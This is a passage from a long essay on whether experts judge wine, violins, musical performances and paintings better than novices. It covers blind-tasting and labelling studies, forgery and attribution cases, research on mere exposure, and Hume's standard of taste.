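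*The odor of colors*, by Ballester and colleagues, tested whether people could recognise a wine's colour by smell. Experts did no better than novices, though they should have had an advantage if they had learned a tighter connection between colour and smell. Both groups could tell red wines from white ones but had trouble with rosés. That trouble may help to explain why pink dye worked so well, since people rely more on colour when smell gives them little information.

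### Prices, labels and music

Price could also be a useful cue if more expensive wines tended to taste better. In *Do More Expensive Wines Taste Better?* (2008), Goldstein, Almenberg and colleagues analysed more than 6,000 ratings by people who didn't know the prices. On average, people enjoyed the more expensive wines slightly less. Drinkers without wine training rated wines about four points lower on a 100-point scale for each tenfold increase in price. Among those with training, ratings appeared to stay level or rise with price.

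Decanter's *Price more important than taste* reports that even trained tasters were only marginally likely to pick the more expensive bottles as better. Their slight preference for these wines could mean that they noticed qualities other drinkers missed. They may also have learned to like the styles that producers charge more for, or have had unusual tastes before any training. Goldstein and colleagues' comparison can't separate these explanations.

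Spence describes a smaller test in which 15 people tasted seven sparkling wines from black glasses. The wines cost from about £18 to £400 a bottle, but how much the tasters enjoyed them was unrelated to price. Only four of the tasters were experts, so the test is better evidence about the price of champagne than about expertise.

Being told a wine's price can change how people rate it, even if the price is false. Decanter mentions an experiment at the California Institute of Technology in which student volunteers preferred the cheapest wine when they tasted without prices. When the researchers gave them misleading prices, they preferred the wine they believed was the most expensive. The volunteers were not experts, so the result doesn't show whether training would have prevented this.

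In *Nothing Good Ever Came from New Jersey* (2014), Ashton studied how a region's reputation affects ratings of its wine. When they knew only the colour of the wines, neither wine club members nor experienced professionals enjoyed Californian reds more than reds from New Jersey. In another tasting, Ashton told people that some of the wines came from New Jersey, but not which ones. They gave lower ratings to the wines they believed were from New Jersey.

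The second result has another possible explanation. Tasters had to guess where each wine came from, and they might have guessed New Jersey because they disliked a wine, rather than disliked it because they thought it was from New Jersey. Bodington describes the tasters as having been told a false origin for each wine, which would have been a stronger test because the researcher would have controlled what they believed.

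Experts also respond to things that have nothing to do with wine. Wang and Spence (2017), in *Assessing the influence of music on wine perception among wine professionals*, played music to 154 people tasting wine at a winemaking conference. Most worked in the trade, and the group had an average of 18 years of tasting experience. They liked the wines much more during music composed to suggest sweetness than during music composed to suggest sourness, and more experienced tasters were affected just as much.

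However, everyone heard the sweet music first, so the order could explain some of the difference. Bodington cites a separate study in which knowledgeable tasters were more likely than others to favour a wine because it came first or last. Background music, unlike colour, carries no information about the wine, so a judge who responds to it is making a mistake.

### Old violins and silent videos

Many players believe that modern makers have never equalled the sound of violins by Stradivari and his contemporaries. Claudia Fritz and colleagues tested this belief in *Player preferences among new and old violins* (2012). In a dimly lit hotel room, 21 experienced violinists wearing dark goggles compared three new violins with two by Stradivari and one by Guarneri del Gesù. The violin they liked best overall was new, and the one they liked least was a Stradivari. Most of the players couldn't tell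 whether the instrument they would most like to take home was old or new.

A hotel room is a poor place to judge how a violin will sound in a concert, so a second trial by Fritz and colleagues, published in 2014, took place partly in a concert hall. Ten well-known soloists tried six old Italian violins and six new ones in two 75-minute sessions. Six of the ten chose a new violin for an imaginary concert tour, and the soloists' guesses about which violins were old were no better than chance. In a later study, listeners in halls in Paris and New York also preferred the new violins on average and couldn't tell which ones were old.

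These players could hear and feel differences between instruments, and many had strong preferences, but they couldn't use those differences to identify the famous violins. The trial included too few instruments to represent all old violins or to prove that new ones are better in general. But if the old ones were as much better as their prices suggest, the soloists should have noticed.

In music competitions, the sight of the performer may distract judges from the sound. For *Sight over sound in the judgment of music performance* (2013), Chia-Jung Tsay took six-second clips of the top three finalists in ten international classical competitions and asked people to pick the winner. People who watched silent video were right nearly half the time, while those who only heard the sound were right about a quarter of the time, compared with a third for guessing. Professional musicians did no better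 than novices, although almost all the professionals had said sound would matter most.

The competition jurors both saw and heard the performers, so their verdicts may well have been based partly on appearance. But the result has other possible explanations. A player's movements can reflect her phrasing and control, so a silent video may contain real information about the music. Finalists at this level may also sound too alike to tell apart in six seconds, whereas a jury that listened to the whole performance would have had much more to go on.

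Attempts to repeat Tsay's work have had mixed results. Mehr, Scannell and Winner (2018) reproduced the advantage of silent video, but their title describes the effects as having "limited interpretability". Wilbiks and Yi (2022) could not reproduce Tsay's related 2014 finding that novices could judge ensembles from brief silent clips. The advantage therefore seems real for Tsay's original clips, but it may not hold for music competitions generally.

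### Paintings in museums and in the street

In *Looking Expensive*, Li (2024) studied how the setting in which a painting is shown affects people with different levels of expertise. She sorted the participants, mostly students and professional artists, into novices, quasi-experts and experts by how much they said they knew about art. On a screen, she showed them 16 paintings, each digitally placed in a museum or a street, and asked for their highest bid at an imaginary auction. Half of the paintings were established works from art reference books, and the rest were by emerging artists and on sale online.

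The table converts Li's averages, which are on a logarithmic scale, back into approximate dollars.

| Group | Museum | Street | Established | Unestablished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 2,800 | 1,700 | 2,100 | 2,200 |
| Quasi-experts | 8,900 | 6,600 | 24,500 | 2,500 |
| Experts | 48,000 | 13,000 | 417,000 | 1,400 |

Experts bid nearly four times as much for paintings in a museum, although Li had expected them to ignore the setting. Novices bid about 1.6 times as much. The evidence that the setting influenced experts more than novices is borderline, because the test of whether the effect varied with expertise fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.053), and there were only 37 experts.

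Paying more for a painting in a museum can also be reasonable. Li asked about bids, and buyers have good reason to pay more for a work with a respectable history of ownership. In a companion study, *How Context and Painting Attributes Affect Aesthetic Judgment Across Expertise* (2025), people rated the paintings' aesthetic merit instead of pricing them. The setting had no significant effect overall, and novices preferred paintings in the street. Experts may therefore treat a museum as evidence of what a painting is worth without finding the painting more beautiful there.

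In both studies, the gap between established and unestablished paintings grew with expertise. Li didn't tell the bidders which paintings were established, so the established works may simply have been better in ways that novices didn't notice. The effect on aesthetic ratings remained after Li allowed for how familiar people were with the paintings. Experts could still have been deferring to famous names, though, because they might recognise a famous painter's style in a picture they had never seen.

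An experiment described by PsyPost comes closer to isolating the effect of a name. Art experts appreciated the same photograph more when it carried a false copyright notice from the Museum of Modern Art. Laypeople's appreciation depended on how attractive they found the photograph, whereas the experts' depended more on their admiration for the supposed artist.

### What blind testing can separate

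Researchers can hide a cue to see how well a judge does without it, or falsify it to see how much she relies on it. To find out whether she is right to rely on it, they must also give her the true cue and compare her verdicts with an answer key.

Suppose a taster can name the grape correctly for 60% of wines in black glasses and 75% in clear ones. When researchers dye the wines to mislead her, she is right about only 35% in clear glasses. The last figure makes her look foolish if it appears alone. But if a share p of the wines she meets are dyed, looking at the colour gives her an accuracy of

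0.75(1 − p) + 0.35p = 0.75 − 0.40p

This is higher than 0.60 if fewer than 37.5% of the wines are dyed. Hardly any wine is dyed outside a laboratory, so she should look at the colour.

Goldstein and colleagues found that ordinary drinkers didn't enjoy more expensive wines more when they tasted them blind, so price is a poor guide to what these drinkers will enjoy. If knowing that a wine is expensive makes a drinker enjoy it more, her pleasure is real, but it doesn't show that she has noticed anything better in the wine itself. A trained drinker may be able to learn a little about a wine from its price.

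Paintings usually have no answer key that shows how much a name should count. A museum's choice of a photograph might be reasonable evidence that it has merit, since curators have presumably compared it with many others, but the evidence is much weaker if they were following the artist's reputation. The experiment with the false copyright notice can show that the museum's name influenced the experts, but not how far they should have trusted it.

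Blind testing can also hide things that a judge ought to consider. A white wine that has turned brown may be spoiled, but a judge drinking from a black glass cannot see the colour. A judge predicting how a wine will age needs to know its vintage. Li cites a study in which people gave paintings lower ratings when a label described them as copies. The lower ratings would be unfair if people were judging only the arrangement of colours, but they make sense if people were judging originality. Likewise, a pianist's gestures may be part of a concert, though they are irrelevant to a recording.

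A competition could tell judges the vintage or the artist's name without letting it shape their first impression. Judges would score each entry blind and record the score, then learn this information and score the entry again. They would have to give a reason for any change. A judge might raise her score because the vintage usually ages well, which others can check against older bottles. If her only reason is that the producer is famous, the organisers can keep her first score.

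## Do trained eyes agree about art?

Art experts do two jobs that are easy to confuse. They attribute works, which means deciding who made them and whether they are genuine, and they judge how good the works are. A question of attribution has a right answer in principle, because a particular person painted the picture, even if nobody can now find out who. No fact of that kind determines how good the picture is.

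### Who painted it?

In the 1870s Giovanni Morelli, an Italian politician and critic trained as a doctor, developed something like a procedure for working out who had painted a picture. He reasoned that a painter thinks hard about a face or a pose, and that pupils and copyists imitate those parts carefully. Few people pay much attention to an earlobe or a fingernail, so each painter tends to paint these in his own habitual way. Morelli noted how a painter usually shaped ears, hands and other small details in pictures known to be his, then looked for the same shapes in the doubtful picture.

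Morelli's best-known success was a sleeping Venus in Dresden. The gallery listed it as a later copy of a Titian, but Morelli attributed it to Giorgione, a Venetian who died in 1510. A sixteenth-century writer had described a Venus by Giorgione with a Cupid, and X-rays later showed a Cupid under the paint at the figure's feet. This supports Morelli's attribution, but it is weaker evidence than a blind test, because the writer's notes had been in print since 1800 and Morelli could have relied on them. Some scholars now think that Titian painted much of the picture.

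Morelli's method depends on the reference pictures. If one of them is by somebody else, the expert learns the wrong painter's way of drawing ears. A painter's habits may also change over a career, an assistant may have painted the hands, and a forger who has read Morelli can copy the earlobes.

*The Supper at Emmaus* is the most famous case of experts misjudging a painting. In 1937 Abraham Bredius, a leading authority on Dutch painting, announced it as a newly discovered Vermeer and called it the painter's masterpiece. Agents of the dealer Joseph Duveen saw the picture in Paris and dismissed it as a fake, but Bredius's opinion prevailed, and a museum in Rotterdam bought it in 1938. In 1945 the Dutch authorities arrested the painter Han van Meegeren for selling another supposed Vermeer to the Nazi leader Hermann Göring, and he confessed that he had painted both. Chemists then found a synthetic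 resin in his paint that did not exist in Vermeer's time.

A few people went on believing in the *Emmaus*, and in the 1960s the American chemist Bernard Keisch tested its white lead paint. Such paint contains a little radioactive lead-210, half of which decays every 22 years. Traces of radium in the paint keep producing more, and after a few centuries the two are about equally radioactive. In each gram of lead from the *Emmaus*, Keisch measured about 8.5 decays a minute from lead-210 and 0.8 from radium. The excess of 7.7 must have been larger in the past. If the paint had been 300 years old, the excess would originally have been

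7.7 × 2^(300/22) ≈ 98,000

decays a minute, which is far too high for lead from ordinary ore. The paint had to be modern.

Tests like this are better at ruling a painter out than at confirming him, because a pupil of Rembrandt's would have used much the same materials as his master. Bredius bought *Saul and David* in 1898 as a Rembrandt. The art historian Horst Gerson rejected it in 1969, and the Mauritshuis museum in The Hague stopped presenting it as a secure Rembrandt. Its conservators later found that someone had cut up the canvas and reassembled it from 15 pieces, and that overpaint hid much of the original. After cleaning and studying it for eight years, the museum announced in 2015 that Rembrandt had painted it after all. The technical work removed obstacles to the attribution and showed that the materials were right, but experts still had to judge whether the brushwork was good enough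 to be Rembrandt's. If they are correct, Bredius was right about this painting, despite his serious mistake about the *Emmaus*.

We can't use such cases to estimate how often experts are right, because people remember spectacular mistakes like the *Emmaus*, while an undetected forgery still counts as a success for whoever authenticated it. The catalogues do show how much experts can disagree. Bredius accepted more than 600 paintings as Rembrandts in 1935, and Gerson accepted about 420 in 1969, so for each of nearly 200 pictures, one of them was wrong.

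Few controlled studies have measured how accurately experts attribute pictures. A good study would show experts a mix of genuine works, copies and forgeries that they had not seen before, without labels or ownership histories. Each picture's origin would be known from documents or technical evidence. Kornell and Bjork gave students roughly this kind of test after teaching them to recognise painters' styles from a few examples, but the students were beginners and the pictures included no fakes.

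The proportion of fakes in the test would strongly affect how reliable an expert looked. The same expert would look less reliable in a well-run museum, where few pictures are fake, than in a dubious saleroom, where many are. Suppose she correctly accepts 90% of genuine pictures and correctly rejects 90% of fakes. If 10 pictures out of 100 are fake, she will reject 9 fakes and 9 genuine works, so half of her rejections will be mistakes. If 50 are fake, she will reject 45 fakes and 5 genuine works, so only a tenth will be.

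### Artists, children and animals

In 2011, Angelina Hawley-Dolan and Ellen Winner tested the common complaint about abstract paintings that a child could have made them. They showed art students and psychology students pairs of pictures, one by an abstract expressionist and the other by a child or an animal such as a chimpanzee or an elephant. The students said which picture they liked more and which they thought was the better work of art. Some pairs had no labels, some had correct labels, and some had the labels switched.

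Art students and psychology students both chose the professional's picture more often than chance, about two times out of three, and they still tended to do so when the labels were switched. The art students liked the professional works more often than the psychology students did, but the two groups didn't differ in which works they judged to be better. The art students' training seems to have affected what they liked more than how they judged quality.

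This experiment can show whether students chose the artist's picture over a child's, but not whether they chose the better one. A student could pick the artist's picture because it looks more deliberate, and the students did mention the maker's intentions more often when explaining why they had chosen a professional work. They also failed to choose the artist's work one time in three. The result refutes the claim that nobody can tell the difference, but these pairs were easier to judge than two works by professional painters, which is the choice a jury faces.

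### How far experts agree about merit

Hekkert and Van Wieringen (1996), in *Beauty in the Eye of Expert and Nonexpert Beholders*, asked for judgements of that harder kind. Professional art experts and non-experts with an active interest in art rated slides of works by young artists, in sets of 10 to 20. Because the artists were young, the experts could not rely on famous names, which can affect their opinion of a picture, as a museum setting can. The table shows the intraclass correlations within each group.

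| Scale | Experts | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|
| Originality | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Craftsmanship | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| Quality | 0.22 | 0.16 |

All of these values are low. If they describe single raters, less than a quarter of the variation in an expert's scores came from differences between the works that other experts also perceived. The experts agreed slightly more than the non-experts about quality and slightly less about originality.

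The experts' clearest advantage was in judging craftsmanship, perhaps because it takes some training to know which effects are hard to achieve. The formula for averaging ratings implies that a gallery would need about 15 experts or 46 non-experts to produce average craftsmanship scores with a reliability of 0.80, and about 14 experts or 21 non-experts to do the same for quality.

The two groups' judgements correlated significantly for originality but not for craftsmanship or quality. Their standards for those two may still have had something in common. In a set of 15 works, a correlation has to exceed about 0.51 to be statistically significant, so a comparison within one set could easily miss a moderate correlation.

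Experts also seemed to mean something different by quality than non-experts did. Their ratings of originality and quality correlated at 0.88, compared with 0.40 for non-experts. Hekkert and Van Wieringen conclude that experts attach much more value to originality. This is plausible, since people who have seen thousands of pictures may be bored by a competent picture of a familiar kind. But the same people gave both ratings, and an expert who liked a work might have rated it higher on every scale. Having different experts rate originality and quality would show how much this effect contributed to the 0.88 correlation.

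Art schools could presumably teach students to value originality, and their graduates would then agree with one another more about quality. But a non-expert who cares more about craftsmanship hasn't necessarily overlooked anything.

### Shared and private taste

Researchers distinguish shared taste, which people have in common, from private taste, which is particular to each person. *The interplay of objective and subjective factors in empirical aesthetics* (Chamberlain, 2022) reviews two studies by Edward Vessel and colleagues that compared shared and private taste for different kinds of picture. In the earlier study, people chose which of two images they preferred, and the researchers correlated each person's preferences with everyone else's. Agreement was 46% for photographs of real scenes and 20% for abstract images. The later study used many more pictures and found agreement of 66% for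 faces, 29% for natural landscapes, 12% for architecture and 8% for visual art.

In the earlier study, people's preferences in the first half of the session matched those in the second half well for both kinds of image, so their disagreement about abstract images wasn't just noise. By contrast, most of the variance that wine judges don't share comes from their inability to repeat their own scores. People who disagree about an abstract picture may each hold a steady opinion, at least for an afternoon, so a course that only made them more self-consistent would do little to bring their opinions closer.

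*Shared liking and association valence for representational art but not abstract art*, by Schepman, Rodway and colleagues, repeated Vessel's comparison using paintings and drawings that were not famous, instead of photographs and computer-made patterns. Eighteen students rated 20 representational and 20 abstract works on scales from 1 to 7. The table gives the average correlation between two students' ratings.

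| Rating | Representational | Abstract |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| Attractiveness | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| Interest | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Colourfulness | 0.50 | 0.55 |

The students agreed more about how colourful the abstract works were than they did about the representational ones. Evidently they could see the abstract works clearly enough and use the scale in similar ways. They disagreed about whether they liked them, and more training in noticing differences wouldn't necessarily change that.

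In a second experiment, Schepman and colleagues tested whether people agree more about representational art because it brings similarly pleasant or unpleasant thoughts to mind. They asked 24 adults to write down what each work made them think of and rate how pleasant or unpleasant those thoughts were. The ratings were more alike for representational works than for abstract ones. Most people have pleasant associations with a garden, whereas a red rectangle might remind one person of a sunset and another of an accident. Like the first experiment, the second found more agreement about representational art, and it avoided a weakness of the first, in which every student had seen the representational works before the abstract ones.

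Chamberlain points out that shared taste may come from shared experience rather than from anything in the picture. Low agreement among ordinary viewers does not show that there is nothing to learn about abstract art, either.

A brief lesson may shift people's preferences in art a little. van Paasschen, Bacci and Melcher (2015), in *The Influence of Art Expertise and Training on Emotion and Preference Ratings*, had 40 novices and 20 experts rate 100 abstract works and 50 portraits in a laboratory, and again in an Italian museum several days later. The experts found the works more beautiful than the novices did and wanted them more, but reported much the same emotions. Before the museum visit, half of the novices had a brief lesson on the style and history of such works, which had a small effect on their ratings compared with those of the other novices. This effect doesn't show whether they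 had learned to see more in the art.

### Does familiarity make paintings seem better?

Art experts have usually seen the same famous pictures many times. If familiarity alone makes a picture more likeable, as research on mere exposure suggests, they might agree about great art without noticing anything that other people miss.

Cutting (2003) looked for this effect with Impressionist paintings. He took 66 works that had belonged to Gustave Caillebotte, a rich painter who bought his friends' pictures, and matched each with a similar work by the same artist. He and an assistant then searched Cornell University's libraries and found 4,232 reproductions of the 132 images in 980 books. He used the number of reproductions of each picture as a rough measure of how likely people were to have come across it.

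When 166 students saw each pair of pictures side by side, they preferred the more often reproduced one 59% of the time. They said they recognised fewer than 3% of the images, so they were probably not just choosing pictures they remembered. The rate was 59% both for students who had taken an art history course and for those who hadn't. The preference tended to be stronger when the difference in the number of reproductions was bigger, with a correlation of 0.54 across the pairs. A smaller group of lecturers and graduate students preferred the more reproduced picture 57% of the time.

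Publishers may reproduce the better pictures more often, in which case the students might have been responding to quality. Cutting's evidence against this includes a test of 63 children aged six to nine, who had seen little Impressionist art. He showed them 24 of the pairs, and they chose the more reproduced picture only 51% of the time. But the children may have been too young to appreciate what made those pictures better. They seemed to like bright colours, and their choices did not match the adults'.

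His other evidence is an experiment in which he showed a new class about a dozen of the paintings at the start of each of 21 lectures, for about two seconds each and without comment. Over the term, the class saw the less reproduced picture from each of 51 pairs four times and the more reproduced one once. At the end, 116 students chose the more reproduced picture 48% of the time, whereas the class two years earlier had chosen it 57% of the time from the same pairs. A few seconds of exposure had apparently changed about one choice in eleven.

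The study compared two classes rather than groups chosen at random, so the classes may have differed in other ways. Its result is still evidence against the idea that the original preference reflected quality alone, because brief showings cannot make a painting better. Quality could still play a role, as Cutting accepts, but he thinks exposure explains the results more simply. He argues that museums and publishers keep showing pictures the public already knows, which helps to keep them famous. If he is right, a picture's lasting fame is somewhat weaker evidence of its merit than it seems.

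All of Cutting's paintings were by respected artists. In *Mere Exposure to Bad Art*, Meskin, Phelan and colleagues (2013) tested whether exposure would also make people like bad paintings more. For the bad paintings they chose works by Thomas Kinkade, a best-selling American painter of glowing cottages, and for the good ones, landscapes by the Victorian painter John Everett Millais. According to *University of Tennessee lecturer investigates response to 'bad' art* (2013), 57 students saw some of the paintings more often than others in classes over seven weeks, then rated all 60 images on a 10-point scale. The more often they had seen a Kinkade, the less they liked it. Their liking for the Millais paintings did not change significantly.

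Accounts of the Millais result differ. University of Leeds' *Does increased exposure to a piece of art make us like it* quotes one of the researchers as saying that students liked Millais more after exposure, and Hyperallergic's *Bad Art Definitely Bad, Science Confirms* also describes a rise. Most likely, the ratings rose by an amount too small to distinguish from chance. The experiment therefore gives good reason to think that exposure affected ratings of the two painters differently, but only weak evidence that it raised ratings of Millais.

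Meskin and colleagues suggest that repeated viewing let the students see what was wrong with the Kinkades, such as their garish colours and stale imagery. Meskin compares this to drinking badly made beer, which may seem all right at the first sip but becomes undrinkable after a few glasses. If this explanation is right, the students became better judges through exposure alone, without teaching or feedback.

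Nobody tested whether they had. The students reported only how much they liked the paintings, and they might have liked the Kinkades less because they were bored. The research that van Paasschen and colleagues review suggests that people get bored sooner with simple images than with complex ones, and that exposure effects are generally weaker for paintings than for other images. The students might also have been annoyed. Zajonc, Markus and Wilson found in *Exposure Effects and Associative Learning* that exposure increased liking even for things people had disliked at first, except when something unpleasant accompanied every showing. The same exception might apply to a student who winced each time a Kinkade appeared. Meskin and colleagues argue, however, that the Kinkades were not negative stimuli in the sense psychologists usually mean.

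### What one bad painter can show

In *Mere Exposure and Aesthetic Realism*, Cutting objects that one bad artist cannot represent all bad art. He would want at least two bad painters and two good ones, all from the same period, with similar results within each pair. Kinkade and Millais worked more than a century apart and differ in much besides merit, including style and fame. Hyperallergic notes that more of the participants had heard of Millais than of Kinkade. Any of these differences might have produced the result, and adding more of Kinkade's paintings wouldn't help, because the same differences would remain.

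The results for a single painter are still enough to refute the claim that exposure always increases liking, because the students did not come to like Kinkade more after seeing more of his work. Cutting does not dispute this. He says that he never denied the importance of quality and ignored it only because he had no way to measure it.

Choosing the bad painters is a further problem. Meskin, Moore and colleagues' *How do you know if 'bad' art really is bad?* proposes repeated exposure as a rough test of whether a work is bad. The researchers considered using the painter Armen Eloyan in a follow-up experiment, but dropped him because his pictures had grown on them. They reasoned that if his work were bad, they should have started to like it less. But an experiment can't test whether people come to dislike bad art if the researchers leave out every bad painter they come to like. Critics who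 take no part in the experiment should choose the painters before anyone sees the results.

The exposure effect does not always appear, even with simpler material. Chow (2022) reports four online experiments in which seeing faces repeatedly didn't make younger or older adults like them more. This is a reason to repeat the classroom painting experiments with larger groups, although viewing faces on a home computer is a different test.

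The philosopher Bence Nanay raises a more basic difficulty in *Perceptual learning, the mere exposure effect and aesthetic antirealism*. Both experiments measured how much people liked pictures they had already seen, and seeing one landscape by Sisley may make a person like that landscape without affecting her view of his other work. Nanay also doubts that a reaction lasting a second or so counts as a considered judgement. The philosopher Richard Wollheim spent about two hours on average in front of a painting before judging it, although the critic Clement Greenberg was known for making up his mind in a split second.

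A better experiment would include several good and several bad painters, show students half of each painter's pictures over a term, and test them on the other half. If the students had only got used to particular images, their liking for the unseen pictures wouldn't change. If they had learned to see a painter's faults, they should like his unseen pictures less too, and be able to point out the faults. The researchers could check this by altering some pictures, for example toning down the colours, and asking the students which version was the original.

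The experts who rated the young artists had probably never seen those particular works, so familiarity with individual pictures can't explain why they agreed as much as they did. But they had spent years looking at similar art in the same museums and magazines, and might have come to like the styles they saw most often.

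## What makes one judge better than another when there is no answer key?

If art experts may agree only out of shared habit, people need another reason to believe one critic over another. The best-known attempt to give one is Hume's *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), which begins with two common beliefs that seem to conflict. One is that beauty is a feeling in the person who looks or reads, so nobody's feeling can be mistaken. The other is that a reader who considers John Ogilby, a minor seventeenth-century translator, Milton's equal is wrong. Hume accepted that beauty is a feeling, but argued that some people's feelings are a better guide to it than others'.

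### The key in the cask

Hume borrowed a story from *Don Quixote* in which two of Sancho Panza's kinsmen taste a cask of wine that people believe to be excellent. Both call the wine good, but one notices a slight taste of leather and the other a slight taste of iron. Everybody laughs at them until they empty the cask and find an old key on a leather thong at the bottom.

The key proves that the kinsmen noticed something real that other people missed. It doesn't prove that the wine was good, or show how much a hint of leather should count against it. Each man also seems to have missed the taste that the other found, so their reports together were better than either alone.

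Critics rarely find a key, but Hume thought that the rules of art, meaning generalisations about what has pleased people in many countries and ages, could do the same job. A good critic can silence a bad one by using works he already enjoys to get him to accept a rule, then showing that it also applies to the work they are arguing about. If he felt nothing there, he has to admit that he missed something. Windsor (2023), in *Not Circular*, imagines two visitors comparing Caravaggios in the National Gallery in London. One points out that a disciple's receding hand is far too large, and the other has to admit that he hadn't noticed. Windsor adds that such a rule gives only provisional evidence, because the same disproportion might not be a fault in a cubist picture.

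Noticing faint qualities is one of five marks of what Hume called a true judge. He thought that few people had all five, and that the joint verdict of those who did was the standard of taste. Most of the marks could be tested in ways he didn't propose.

| Mark | What the judge can do | A possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Delicate sentiment | Notice faint qualities in a mixture | Add a trace of something to a wine, or alter a detail of a picture |
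| Practice | Form a clear impression of each part of a work | Compare the same person before and after training |
| Comparison | Place a work among better and worse ones | Check which other works the judge knows |
| Freedom from prejudice | Forget friendship, rivalry and local custom | Compare verdicts with and without the maker's name |
| Strong sense | See how the parts fit together and serve the work's purpose | Ask about the plot, structure or argument |

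A judge who passed all these tests would notice more than other people and be harder to mislead. Whether her verdicts would also be better depends on Hume's further claim that certain qualities naturally please anyone whose faculties are in good order. If he is right, people who do well on the five marks should agree with each other more than people who do badly. The experts who rated young artists' work agreed slightly more about quality than the non-experts, but this is weak support because nobody had tested them for the five marks.

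### Is the argument circular?

In 1967 the philosopher Peter Kivy set out what has become the standard objection to Hume's account, that it is circular. Good works are those that good critics approve, good critics are those with the five marks, and critics with the five marks are those who approve good works. If these definitions are all we have, we can't identify good critics without first knowing which works are good, or the reverse. Kivy thought Hume could partly escape the circle, because we can tell whether someone has good sense or is free from prejudice without first deciding which works are good.

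Delicacy is harder to establish independently. A taster can prove that she detected leather, but a critic also has to feel whether a quality is a beauty or a blemish, and people disagree about which. The philosopher Jeffrey Wieand points out that true judges might exist even if nobody could identify them. Windsor replies that such judges would be useless as a standard, and that we would have no reason to believe in them.

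Windsor's own solution starts with works that have pleased people for centuries, whose survival identifies them as good without help from any special class of judge. Critics can extract rules from these works and use them to identify people with delicate taste. Those people can then judge new works, which lack centuries of evidence. Galgut (2012), in *Hume's Aesthetic Standard*, instead compares true judges to judges in certain common law traditions. Windsor objects that true judges cannot help to make the rules if people need the rules to find the judges.

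His solution removes the circularity only if works survive independently of the critics. The philosopher James Noxon doubted that they do, since it is hard to see who would preserve a work except its greatest admirers. Caravaggio fell out of favour in the mid-seventeenth century, and his revival in the twentieth is usually credited to the critic Roberto Longhi. Windsor answers that it doesn't matter who started the revival as long as approval became general and lasted. But admiration prompted by a critic is weaker evidence of a painter's merit than admiration people come to by themselves.

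### Works that last

The case for trusting long-standing agreement among critics is partly statistical. Robson argues in *Aesthetic Testimony and the Test of Time* that many accidental influences can affect a single critic's verdict. At the Queen Elisabeth music competition, for example, the randomly assigned order of performance affected musicians' success. Critics in different centuries meet a work in very different circumstances, so these accidental influences should largely cancel out. Robson quotes the philosopher Frank Sibley, who argued in 1968 that personal bias or a passing fashion could not sensibly explain centuries of agreement about *Oedipus*.

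This argument applies only to works that have lasted. Robson concludes nothing from a work's failure to last, since libraries burn and critics have ignored many artists because of their sex, race or class. Survival can therefore support the view that Sophocles was a great playwright, but not that he was better than a rival whose plays are lost.

Only some of Hume's own examples have held up. Milton still ranks far above Ogilby. Hume thought it just as absurd to call John Bunyan, author of *The Pilgrim's Progress*, the equal of the essayist Joseph Addison, but Robson notes that most modern critics prefer Bunyan. Hume also wrote that the Roman playwright Terence held an undisputed empire over people's minds, but a few paragraphs later he remarked that French and English audiences didn't enjoy one of Terence's best-known comedies.

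A reputation can also last because each generation teaches it to the next, or because people keep seeing the same works, as the exposure experiments suggest. Robson replies that critics often overturn their predecessors' verdicts, and that most works by privileged artists disappear despite their advantages. Privilege therefore isn't enough to make a work last, but luck, rather than quality, could still explain which works survived.

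An experiment with pop songs suggests how large a part luck can play. Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts (2006) let more than 14,000 people listen to songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some participants couldn't see other people's choices. The rest were split into eight groups and saw how often their own group had downloaded each song. Songs that did best among people choosing independently rarely did badly in any group, and the worst rarely did well, but the others could end up almost anywhere. If literary reputations work in a similar way, a book that has lasted is probably not bad, but it may be no better than many forgotten ones.

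The best evidence for or against Hume's idea that some qualities please people everywhere would come from groups of readers who had no contact with each other. Suppose readers in several countries read the same fifty unfamiliar plays without knowing who wrote them or how they were regarded. It would support Hume if they all favoured the same few, and count against him if each country consistently preferred different plays.

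### Why care what these judges enjoy?

Even if true judges exist and people can identify them, someone who loves Thomas Kinkade's paintings of cottages might still ask why the judges' pleasures should matter to her. In *Hume's Standard of Taste* (2002), the philosopher Jerrold Levinson called this the real problem, because a standard that settles which feelings are correct doesn't give anyone a reason to want the correct ones.

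He answers that she would probably be better off. Works that have pleased people across many periods and cultures seem unusually able to reward attention, so people who can appreciate them fully are likely to be good at finding other rewarding works. Their verdicts can help her predict what she could come to enjoy, which may be better than what she enjoys now. Hume had observed that many people, left to themselves, have only a faint sense of beauty but can relish a fine stroke once someone points it out.

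This makes the value of good judges partly a question of fact. Researchers could randomly assign people to spend a year following the recommendations of either a respected critic or a friend with similar tastes. Levinson's argument would be stronger if the critic's followers found more works they wanted to return to, and weaker if they did no better or got less pleasure overall because they had stopped enjoying their old favourites. This may happen, since Hume himself wrote that inferior work gives pain to a person used to the best.

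Levinson later raised a different worry in *Artistic Worth and Personal Taste*. If everyone tried to become an ideal critic, people might lose the individual tastes that help make them who they are. He offered several solutions. *Levinson on the Aesthetic Ideal* argues that these solutions fail, but also that the problem may not be real.

### Differences that are nobody's fault

Hume left some room for individual taste. A reader's favourite may be Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and Hume thought it pointless to ask which preference is right. He also excused preferences that come from temperament, such as liking comedy more than tragedy, and from the customs of one's own country. A critic can prefer comedy and still recognise a good tragedy, and she goes wrong only if she condemns every kind of writing except her favourite.

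In practice it may be hard to tell an innocent difference from a defect. Two readers who disagree about a poem could try to show each other what they have noticed, and could judge it again a month later. If each can see everything the other sees, and both keep their verdicts, there is little reason to say that either is mistaken. The research on shared and private taste suggests that such cases may be common for abstract pictures. Hume expected innocent differences to affect only the degree of praise or blame, which may be too optimistic for some kinds of art.

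Hume also refused to extend this tolerance to morals. He thought readers should accept princesses who carry water, because manners change, but he counted it as a fault that Homer sometimes describes cruelty without condemning it. An equally careful reader might call that objection an eighteenth-century prejudice. A judge's own values therefore partly determine what counts as a fault in the work and what counts as a difference between readers.

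Windsor suggests giving up a single standard and allowing many "worlds" of taste, each with its own good judges. The best judge of some dance music, for instance, may be somewhat intoxicated. This fits the evidence that expertise is often narrow. But the smaller the worlds become, the less useful a standard is for showing that a judgement is wrong. Three friends who love the same records could declare themselves a world, and outsiders would have no grounds for correcting them.

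### Does refined taste just mark class?

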